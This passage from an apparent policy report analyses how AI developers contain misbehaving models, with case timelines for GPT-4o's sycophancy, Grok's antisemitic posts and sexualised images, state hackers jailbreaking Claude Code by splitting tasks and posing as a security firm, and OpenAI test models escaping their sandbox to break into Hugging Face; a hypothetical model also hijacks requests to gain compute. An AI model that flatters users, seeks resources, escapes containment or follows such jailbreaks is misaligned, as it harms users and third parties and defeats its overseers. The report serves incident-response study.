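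Egan and colleagues recommend that the government build its own technical expertise, prepare plans for particular AI emergencies and rehearse them with the companies, without taking over the companies' work. They also recommend that it draft a scheme for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary cooperation breaks down. Such preparation could let a government decide weeks sooner, but if a model runs on a developer's servers, officials would still need the developer to carry out the decision.

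## What can an AI developer switch off, and what is beyond its reach?

A developer that decides, or is ordered, to act on a dangerous hosted model can turn it off entirely or take a narrower step, such as blocking one customer, removing one feature or filtering one kind of answer. These narrower steps are possible because users reach the model through several layers of software that the developer mostly controls. It has no such control over a copy of the model that somebody else holds.

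### From a request to an answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to find a cheap flight and book it. The service checks the user's account and how many requests the user has made that hour. A safety classifier, usually a smaller AI model trained to spot dangerous material, may check the message. The service then adds the system prompt, standing instructions that users normally don't see, and sends it with the message to the main model. That model consists of weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine how it responds. To book the flight, the model has to use tools, which are other programs such as a web browser or a payment system. A second classifier may check the answer before the user sees it.

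Many businesses connect their own software to the model through an API, which lets the software send requests automatically. Some buy that access from a cloud company that runs the model in partnership with the developer.

| Layer | What the developer can change | What the change leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Block a customer, or admit only approved ones | The same abilities for everyone still admitted |
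| Safety classifiers | Block more kinds of request or answer | Requests disguised well enough to pass |
| System prompt | Tell the model to avoid a topic or a tone | The underlying ability |
| Tools | Disconnect the browser or the payment system | Harmful advice |
| Weights | Retrain the model or load an older version | Faults that the older version shares |
| Partner clouds | Require the partner to make the same change | Copies whose operators haven't acted yet |

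Account settings, filters and tools are the quickest to change. The developer can also change a system prompt in minutes, but businesses that use the API often write their own, so a correction to the developer's chatbot may not reach them. Users can also easily get around a system prompt with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Retraining takes much longer, and the developer then has to check that it hasn't made the model worse in other ways.

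Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a guide for organisations that run AI, divides the response into three stages. In the first hour, responders should block known harmful inputs, switch on filters and restrict access. Over the first day they should extend those blocks to similar cases, and over the following days or weeks they should fix the classifiers or the model itself. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one successful test doesn't prove that a fix works. The guide therefore recommends close observation after each stage.

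### The range of deployment corrections

A deployment correction is any step a developer takes to limit or withdraw an AI model already in use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, sorts these steps into five groups: limits on who can use the model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, and full shutdown. It covers only models to which the developer or a partner controls access. It gives no timings, so the times in this table are rough estimates for a developer that has built and tested each measure in advance.

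| Measure | What it can stop | Plausible time | What it breaks for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | A known abuser, until they open another account | Minutes | Little, unless the account serves many people |
| Admit only approved customers | Abusers the developer can't identify | About an hour, if the list exists | Everyone else's access |
| Limit requests per hour | Mass-produced propaganda and long automated attacks | Minutes | Heavy users and automated services |
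| Filter outputs | Recognisable dangers, such as malware or virus genomes | Hours for a crude filter, weeks for a good one | Some legitimate work in security and biology |
| Shorten the text the model can handle at once | Trouble that builds up in long sessions | Minutes to hours | Applications that send long documents |
| Disconnect tools | Harmful actions | Minutes to hours | Agents, which carry out tasks by themselves |
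| Forbid a use | Reliance on the model where a failure could hurt people | Days to weeks | Products built for that use |
| Retrain the model | Harmful behaviour in general, if it works | Days to weeks | Possibly some unrelated abilities |
| Return to an older model | Faults that came with the new version | Up to 12 hours | Products that need the newer abilities |
| Shut the model down | All further use of the hosted model | Minutes to hours | Everything built on it |

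The right measure depends on how the harm happens. A limit on requests works well against propaganda, which does damage through volume, but it won't stop a person who needs a single answer about a dangerous pathogen. A filter suits that case better. O'Brien and colleagues note that a common retraining method, rewarding the model for answers people prefer, steers it away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them.

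Developers can also combine measures, for example by keeping the newest model running for hospitals and power companies and moving everyone else to an older one. This protects essential services, but attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue to use the model. For that reason, a developer in one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases decides against keeping its approved customers connected.

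### Who may stop a model at three in the morning?

The framework has four stages, adapted from NIST's older guide to computer security incidents. During preparation, the developer lists possible dangers, decides what evidence will trigger which measure, and writes down who can order it. It also arranges fallbacks with customers who need uninterrupted service, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. If the developer's contracts promise that the service will almost never be down, it will be under pressure to restart a dangerous model, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies.

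Monitoring covers the model's inputs and outputs, regular tests for dangerous abilities, and reports from users and the press. Staff learn to ignore alarms that go off too often, and automatic alarms may cut customers off needlessly. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest mild measures, such as filtering, on weak evidence and a shutdown only on strong evidence. This eases the trade-off between early warnings and false alarms, because a mistaken filter does far less harm than a mistaken shutdown.

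The execution stage begins when someone decides to act. Responders contain the harm, tell the authorities and essential customers, and start on a lasting fix. In the recovery stage, the developer tests the repaired model, ideally with outside help, and decides whether to bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high standard for restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. Waymo's return to the freeways shows why it helps to set that standard in advance.

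In another of their hypothetical cases, about 15% of a model's answers between one and two in the morning have nothing to do with the question, and over the next hour the share rises to 30%. An automatic limit cuts off all but essential customers when unsatisfactory answers pass 3%. By five, the night team has concluded that somebody has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down without asking them, as the plan allows. Later the team finds that the model itself had been hijacking requests to gain computing power.

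The alarm in this story may be slower than it looks, because only about a tenth of the bad answers reach a person who can complain. The rest go straight into other software. If the alarm trips when complaints reach 3% of all answers, a fault that affects 15% of answers can produce complaints about 1.5% at most. The fault has to double before the alarm trips, roughly two hours after the fault began. If complaints were counted only against the answers people read, the alarm would trip in the first hour.

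Letting a night-shift leader stop the model shortens the decision stage by hours but makes mistaken stops more likely. Toyota accepted that risk in its factories, where any worker on the line could pull a cord to halt production. O'Brien and colleagues mention the cord as a precedent but don't recommend how to divide authority.

### What developers say about their readiness

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was one of two developers that described their preparations for AI safety incidents to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, for its 2025 safety index. OpenAI said that it could rapidly roll back models worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use. Its plans included thresholds for escalation, response leads and staff on call. Within the previous year, it had used a rollback to withdraw an overly flattering update to its model GPT-4o.

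Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, gave more detail, saying it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the previous year. It also reported an emergency drill, a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies.

Both accounts come from the companies themselves. In the answers the institute published, OpenAI gives no time for a rollback, and neither company says whether its response leader can shut a model down without higher approval, which older model customers would get, or how long it would keep one ready. The same part of the index has no comparable answers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, though they may have had such plans without describing them. The institute also found no published framework for reporting serious incidents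 at the five American developers it covered, but being ready to report to the government is separate from being ready to stop a model.

Microsoft's guide recommends that an organisation be able to carry out at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, before anyone knows the cause. Z.ai's 12-hour rollback doesn't fail that standard, because rolling back a model worldwide is a bigger job than switching on a filter. But the rollback covers only the service Z.ai runs itself, and Z.ai also publishes the weights of its GLM models for anyone to download.

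### What a shutdown cannot undo

Turning off a model prevents further actions, but it doesn't recall the emails an agent has sent, restore the files it has deleted or return the money it has spent. These losses can mount quickly. O'Brien and colleagues note that in 2012 a fault in trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour.

Harmful answers also accumulate before anyone reacts. Suppose a hosted model handles 10 million requests an hour and gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000. If the developer shuts it down an hour after the problem starts, the model will already have given 1,000 dangerous answers. Halving the time to detection would prevent 500 of them, while making the off-switch a minute faster would prevent about 17.

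People can save and share those answers. If a user has already circulated a design for a pathogen, closing the account may stop the next design but can't contain that one. For harms like this, a developer needs automatic filters that block the answer before it leaves the developer's servers, because any human decision would come too late.

### Copies that other people control

Partners may hold the weights too. A developer might switch off its own service while a cloud company's copy keeps running, so the response isn't complete until the slowest partner has acted. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers record who has the weights and where each copy runs, and contractually require partners to carry out deployment corrections. A cloud company may also be able to cut off computing power to a customer it sees running a dangerous model, even if the model's developer can't reach that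 copy.

This matters most when weights are stolen. The thief gets a working model without the developer's account checks, classifiers or monitoring, and the developer can't turn it off. O'Brien and colleagues also say a model might copy itself to other machines, like a computer worm. Most large-scale uses of AI run in big data centres, so cloud companies might find and stop some of these copies, but smaller models can run without a data centre. According to *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, models that fit on consumer hardware were catching up with the best available models within a year or less by August 2025.

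### When customers want the old model back

A developer can also find it hard to withdraw a model that people depend on. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

The GPT-4o episode shows that a large group of users can make it difficult to withdraw a model, even when they get a newer one in exchange. In an emergency, users might get an older model or none at all, and the company might not be able to explain why without helping attackers. However, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so the episode doesn't show that it would give way over a model it thought dangerous.

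Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as more products depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had built anything on them. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that thousands of applications use. Notice periods can give customers time to prepare for an ordinary retirement, but in an emergency customers will cope only if they already have an alternative.

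### Open-weight models cannot be recalled

A developer that releases an open-weight model permanently gives up nearly all these controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, lists the controls lost: monitoring for misuse, improving safeguards as people find weaknesses, controlling who has access and withdrawing the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model refused a few hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

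The developer's last chance to act therefore comes before release. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for this requirement.

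Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past Z.ai's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so they had a commercial interest in the comparison. Epoch AI, which had no such product to sell, reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. That makes it riskier for browser makers to repair code in public, and no developer can now switch the model off.

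### How much time a restriction buys

Restricting a hosted model can keep an ability from the public only until someone releases an open-weight model that has it too. If *L* is the time between the closed model's release and the arrival of an equally able open one, and *t* is how long the closed model was available before the restriction, then

delay = *L* − *t*,

or zero once *t* exceeds *L*.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the same score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was released 93 days earlier. But that figure grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1, so *L* for this level of ability was 64 days.

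The gap in cybersecurity looks longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models as of mid-October. Its weights had been public for about seven weeks by then, so *L* was roughly five months. That agrees with Fasano and colleagues, who wrote in late September that models comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had arrived. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks by itself, about five months earlier.

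| Days on public release before the restriction | Delay for general ability (*L* = 64 days) | Delay for hacking ability (*L* = about 150 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 days | 150 days |
| 30 | 34 days | 120 days |
| 60 | 4 days | 90 days |
| 90 | None | 60 days |

These values of *L* are uncertain. By Raschka's count, other leading open models took 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 95 days (Kimi K3) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) to match a closed one. Epoch AI's general estimates of the delay averaged three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a delay of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare models for public tests, deliberately or not, so the true delay may be longer than the table suggests.

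It is also uncertain whether hacking ability spreads more slowly than general ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the cybersecurity scores rest on few tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model released in June. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model matched a closed model from six months earlier in general ability and one from four months earlier in hacking. AISI found a gap of four months on short hacking tasks and almost seven on long attacks against a simulated company network.

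The calculation also assumes that no other company hosts an equally able model with weaker safeguards. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026. If Anthropic alone had withdrawn its model, anyone who could get the same help from OpenAI's would have lost little. Restricting one hosted model delays an ability for the full *L* only if competing companies also restrict theirs or have safeguards that work.

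### When the delay is still worth having

Many emergencies involve a single user, a single fault or a short period. If someone is using a model to attack a hospital tonight, blocking the account may save the hospital, even if a similar open model will exist in two months. The time until open models catch up matters when the danger is the ability itself, which any capable person could misuse.

Even then, a short delay can still be worthwhile. Suppose that misuse of a model would cost society $10 million a month and that restricting it costs legitimate users $4 million a month. A two-month delay then yields a net gain of $12 million, and a five-month delay yields $30 million. If misuse would cost only $3 million a month, the same restriction would cause a net loss of $1 million a month, however long it lasted, unless defenders used the time to make later attacks less harmful. If two months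 of repairs cut the later cost of misuse from $3 million a month to $2 million, society would recover the $2 million lost during the restriction within two months of its end. These figures are invented, but they show that the value of a delay depends heavily on how people use the time.

Anthropic tried to use the time in this way by at first giving Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Each flaw still needed a patch, which users then had to install. The typical full fix in Verizon's study takes less time than either delay, but Log4Shell remained in most organisations for much longer. Five months is therefore enough to protect well-run organisations and hosted services, but probably too short for the small towns and forgotten servers that get patches last. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which is barely enough time for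 a software maker to write its patches.

A contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that trying to keep such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should worry less about guardrails and more about security across public and private systems. That is right in the long run, because open models have caught up so quickly. But tightening security takes months, and a restriction gives defenders some of that time. The argument is stronger against restrictions that also shut out defenders, which is a reason to keep approved customers connected when the developer can trust their accounts.

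The harm that restrictions are meant to delay may also be smaller than developers fear. In one comparison, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Yet Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) summarises an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who says that by 6 October, more than a month after the model's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is only mild evidence that the danger was overstated, because a month is a short time and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

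A developer can give defenders more time by warning them before release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. If a developer finds a dangerous ability in its own tests two months before launch and tells defenders then, they would have about 124 days to prepare instead of 64.

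## How quickly have developers acted when public models misbehaved?

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in March 2016 because Twitter users had taught it to post racist messages. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature, because it had drawn Nazi-era German soldiers as members of several races. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 have enough documented dates to compare how long each developer took to notice, contain and fix the problem, and when governments first intervened.

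### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. It also fed people's doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes, and many asked it for personal advice.

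The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the answers receive scores called reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good alone, including better use of the chatbot's memory of its users and a new reward signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

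The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly measured whether the model could help a malicious user, and none of OpenAI's tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the experts who had spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and a week later called that the wrong decision.

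A small trial might have spared most of CrowdStrike's customers. OpenAI ran one, but it didn't help because it measured whether people liked the answers. A longer trial would probably have produced more approving ratings. The only useful warning was the experts' unease, which came before the update reached the public.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored its use over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says removed much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which they spread over about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults. Free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The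 partial fix came three days after the release began, and the full fix came after five.

OpenAI then promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even when the measurements look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations, after releasing this one without an announcement.

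### Sixteen hours of antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on Musk's social network, X. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI told Grok in its published instructions not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. On the evening of 8 July, xAI froze Grok's account, but people could still talk to the chatbot in private.

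The company apologised on Saturday. It blamed a software update that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users, and said the faulty code had been live for 16 hours (Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*). It said the underlying model had not caused the problem (JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*). Czopek thought the new instructions, which xAI had changed two to four days before the freeze, had probably contributed. The response time therefore depends on which change started the problem, and the shorter figure of 16 hours comes from the company.

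A Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok on Wednesday 9 July, less than a day after the freeze, because the chatbot had insulted President Erdogan and his late mother, according to The Times of Israel's *Turkish court orders ban on Musk's AI chatbot Grok*. The ban seems to have been narrower than it sounds, since Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, said the authorities had identified about 50 posts (Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025)). The court was quick because it already had the powers it needed, and it used them to protect a politician from insults. A fast government response can therefore be a bad one, which is a reason to have the legal safeguards that slow other governments down.

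### Grok's sexualised images

On 29 December 2025, X began showing users a feature for altering photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. People used it to undress women in pictures, usually by asking Grok in a public reply, and Grok posted the results publicly too. The practice was already spreading by then. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found that more than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of those people, 81% appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reported.

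In the best-known estimate, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It based these figures on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. Its definition of sexualised included images of anyone in swimwear or underwear, so some may have shown people who had consented, or people who did not exist. A more conservative review by The New York Times (2026) found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

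Governments began to act before the company restricted anything. French ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors on 2 January. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026).

| Date | X and xAI | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X shows users the photo-altering feature | |
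| 2 January 2026 | | French ministers report the images to prosecutors |
| 5 January | | Ofcom demands an explanation |
| 9 January | Grok's X account stops making images for non-paying users | |
| 10 January | | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X announces a ban on undressing real people, for all users | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
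| 16 January | | The Philippines blocks Grok |
| 21 January | | The Philippines lifts its block |
| 23 January | | Malaysia lifts its block |
| 26 January | | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 1 February | | Indonesia lifts its block on conditions |
| 3 February | | The UK's data protection regulator opens an investigation |

The limit on non-paying users came a day before the first of the Indonesian and Malaysian bans, although AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) presents it as a response to them. Ofcom's deadline, which fell on the same day as the limit, is a more likely trigger. X announced the wider restrictions of 14 January only after the bans and California's investigation, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported. The sequence alone can't prove that governments caused either step. X's description of the wider restrictions is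 stronger evidence of government influence, because part of them applied only where existing laws made such images illegal.

The delay mattered because nobody could take back images that others had copied. The Center's estimate implies that Grok made an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day. At that rate, it would have made more than a million, including about 8,000 of children, in the four days between Ofcom's first contact and the limit on non-paying users.

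### What the restrictions left open

The limit of 9 January covered only Grok's replies on X, and paying users were exempt. Anyone could still alter pictures with X's editing button or Grok's separate website and app. Virginia's attorney general, who sued Musk's companies in November 2026, argued that the change "simply made that generation profitable". No court has yet tested that claim, but charging for a harmful feature gives the company a new reason to keep it.

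The restrictions of 14 January were meant to cover paying users too, but a day later several reports suggested that they weren't working yet (The Washington Times, 2026). Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that instructions for getting round the limits were circulating openly by then. The date of the first containment step is therefore known, but there is no date for a full fix.

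The company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and calls sexual images of children "abhorrent". It has filed at least three lawsuits against users it accuses of making illegal or non-consensual images. A determined user can find a jailbreak for almost any model, so the company could not have stopped every such image while keeping the feature, but it could have switched the feature off, as Google did with Gemini's pictures of people.

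Each national block stopped the service only within that country, so Indonesia's did little to protect a woman in Jakarta if the person altering her photograph lived in London. The blocks were probably more useful for bargaining with X. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access after X agreed to safety measures, and Indonesia did so after X gave written guarantees, according to *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (Carmona, 2026). *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (ContentAsia, 2026) dates Indonesia's restoration about a week earlier, but the later date fits the ministry's announcement better. The blocks lasted five days in the Philippines, 12 in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia. Given what Reuters and Wired found afterwards, X may not have fully kept its promises to the governments.

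### What regulators have decided since

Regulators opened cases within days but have decided few of them. Ofcom opened a formal investigation a week after first contacting X. On 3 February it said such investigations usually take months, because it must gather evidence, send the company a provisional decision and consider the reply. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

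The law also limited what Ofcom could investigate. Ofcom's *Investigation* concerns X, where users share images with one another. The Online Safety Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic, in which case it requires only an age check. Ofcom (2026) concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. From 6 February, British law made it a crime to create or request intimate images of people without their consent. Users could then be prosecuted, but Ofcom gained no new power over the chatbot.

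In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok using accounts created for the tests, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. It had found that some users who had not proved their age could see pornography on X, a separate problem from Grok's images. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, so the company can change its site quickly when a regulator identifies a specific fault. In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. By mid-October, nine months after opening the case, it had not issued even a provisional decision.

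The European Commission had not decided its case against X by 3 December, more than ten months after opening it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services in advance. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), X filed three yearly risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse images on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X or closely connected to it. If so, the EU already had a rule that might have prevented some of the harm, but nobody had enforced it. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the week Vergnolle's article was published, 11 months after the images spread.

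Canada moved faster, and its privacy commissioner found in June 2026 that Grok's image tools had broken Canadian privacy law. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws on 23 November. By June, the prospect of such cases was already affecting the accounts of SpaceX, which by then was Grok's parent company. Clubic reported that SpaceX put its legal risks from the chatbot at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. Legal risks that large give a company a reason to prevent another scandal, but the estimate came far too late to affect the decisions of early January.

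### A spying campaign that only the developer could see

Grok's images appeared in public, so anyone could complain about them. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found misuse of its model Claude that outsiders had almost no chance of noticing. It reported on 13 November that a group working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, a programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It said the attackers had succeeded in a few cases.

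The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into small tasks that looked harmless and telling the model it was helping a security firm test its defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. People stepped in at only a few points in each attack.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified organisations that the attackers had targeted and worked with the authorities. The ten days cover the whole response, so the first bans may have come much sooner. Banning each account immediately protects the next victim, but it also alerts the attackers, perhaps before investigators have found their other accounts. The bans could not recover stolen data or stop the group from switching to another company's model.

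The ten days are counted from when Anthropic noticed the campaign, so they exclude the time it took to detect it. Detection may have been the longest stage, since the spies in Mandiant's cases typically went unnoticed for months. An AI developer might detect attackers sooner because it can examine their requests directly, but only the developer has the records that would show how long detection took. Officials could not have banned the accounts themselves, and they depended on Anthropic for information about Claude's part in the attacks.

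### Does the kind of harm decide the speed?

| | GPT-4o flattery | Antisemitic Grok posts | Grok's sexualised images | Espionage with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 April 2025 | 4–8 July 2025 | By 29 December 2025 | Not public |
| First complaint or alarm | By 27 April | By 8 July | By 2 January 2026 | Mid-September 2025 |
| First containment | 27 April | 8 July | 9 January | Within ten days of the alarm |
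| Full fix | 29 April | By 12 July | None by June | Known accounts banned within ten days |
| First government action | None known | 9 July | 2 January | Worked with Anthropic during the ten days |
| Start to first containment | 3 days | 16 hours to 4 days | At least 11 days | Unknown |

Developers acted fastest on the two embarrassing faults, containing both within four days of their start. The company behind the image feature took at least 11 days to limit it even partially, and still had not fully fixed it months later. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure the first and possibly longest part of the delay in the hidden misuse case. These differences are roughly what one would expect if companies delay action when a shutdown costs them money and when most of the harm falls on people who aren't their customers.

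The two Grok cases are the best comparison because they involved the same company, chatbot and social network. In July 2025 xAI froze Grok's account on X within hours of the worst posts. A lack of technical control can't explain its slower response in January. It could have frozen the same account on 2 January, when French ministers complained, while it worked on a better fix. Instead, it waited another week and then left the feature open to paying users.

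The two cases also differed in what the company had to remove. In July it could delete some faulty code without losing anything users valued. In January it would have had to remove a popular tool that also had harmless uses, and building a good filter for such a tool takes longer than switching it off. The company's leaders also seem to have seen the two incidents differently, and public embarrassment speeds up a response only if the people in charge feel embarrassed. On 2 January Musk posted that he couldn't stop laughing at a picture Grok had made of a toaster in a bikini.

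OpenAI's case fits the pattern less well than the table suggests. Users had liked the flattering model in the trial, and people may spend more time with a chatbot that praises them. A company that cared only about usage might have kept the update, but OpenAI began to reverse it within three days. Its staff may have judged that ridicule would hurt the company more than flattery would help it, or they may have thought the model was bad for people. The rollback was also easy because an earlier version was ready to replace the update.

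Four incidents are far too few to settle the question, particularly when two of them come from one company. They are also among the best-publicised cases, and publicity may have made the developers act faster. Companies choose which hidden misuse to disclose, and they can't disclose what they never find. Suppose that developers face 100 hidden campaigns in a year, detect 30 of them and publish the three they handled best, each of which took ten days to stop. The average duration in the published cases would be ten days, even though the 70 undetected campaigns continued until the attackers had what they wanted.

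## What did the Hugging Face breach show about companies as first responders?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later published the dates of the warnings it had missed. The public record of this breach is fuller than that of a less serious incident in September 2025, when Anthropic caught spies using Claude but outsiders could not tell how long the company had taken to notice them.

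Hugging Face ended the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it, even though OpenAI seemed ideally placed to respond first. The models ran on OpenAI's own systems, no customer depended on the test, and staff could stop it without asking anyone outside the company.

### Three missed chances

According to OpenAI's technical report, a team there saw the first signs in late May, when models reached the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders who handled security incidents still did not know how much these signs mattered.

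On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the models' activity knocked out an internal system. The next day, responders found that the models had taken control of it, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The company took the system offline, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The models were back on the internet within about a day.

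*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch the next day to ask whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, and this time staff began to stop the tests. While cleaning up on 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials that the models had used and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them in the attack. OpenAI discovered from this its own part in the breach, which it admitted publicly on 21 July.

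The alert on 19 July came from an attack on OpenAI's own network, which was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. If the models had not attacked that network, the company might have taken even longer to find out what they had done at Hugging Face.

### Where the time went

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First signs to the alert that ended the tests (late May to 19 July) | About 54 days |
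| First alert to the start of the attack (27 June to 9 July) | 12 days |
| Incident opened to testing resumed (5 to 7 July) | 2 days |
| Testing resumed to the start of the attack (7 to 9 July) | 2 days |
| Start of the attack to the alert that ended the tests (9 to 19 July) | 10 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's discovery of its own role (16 to 20 July) | 4 days |
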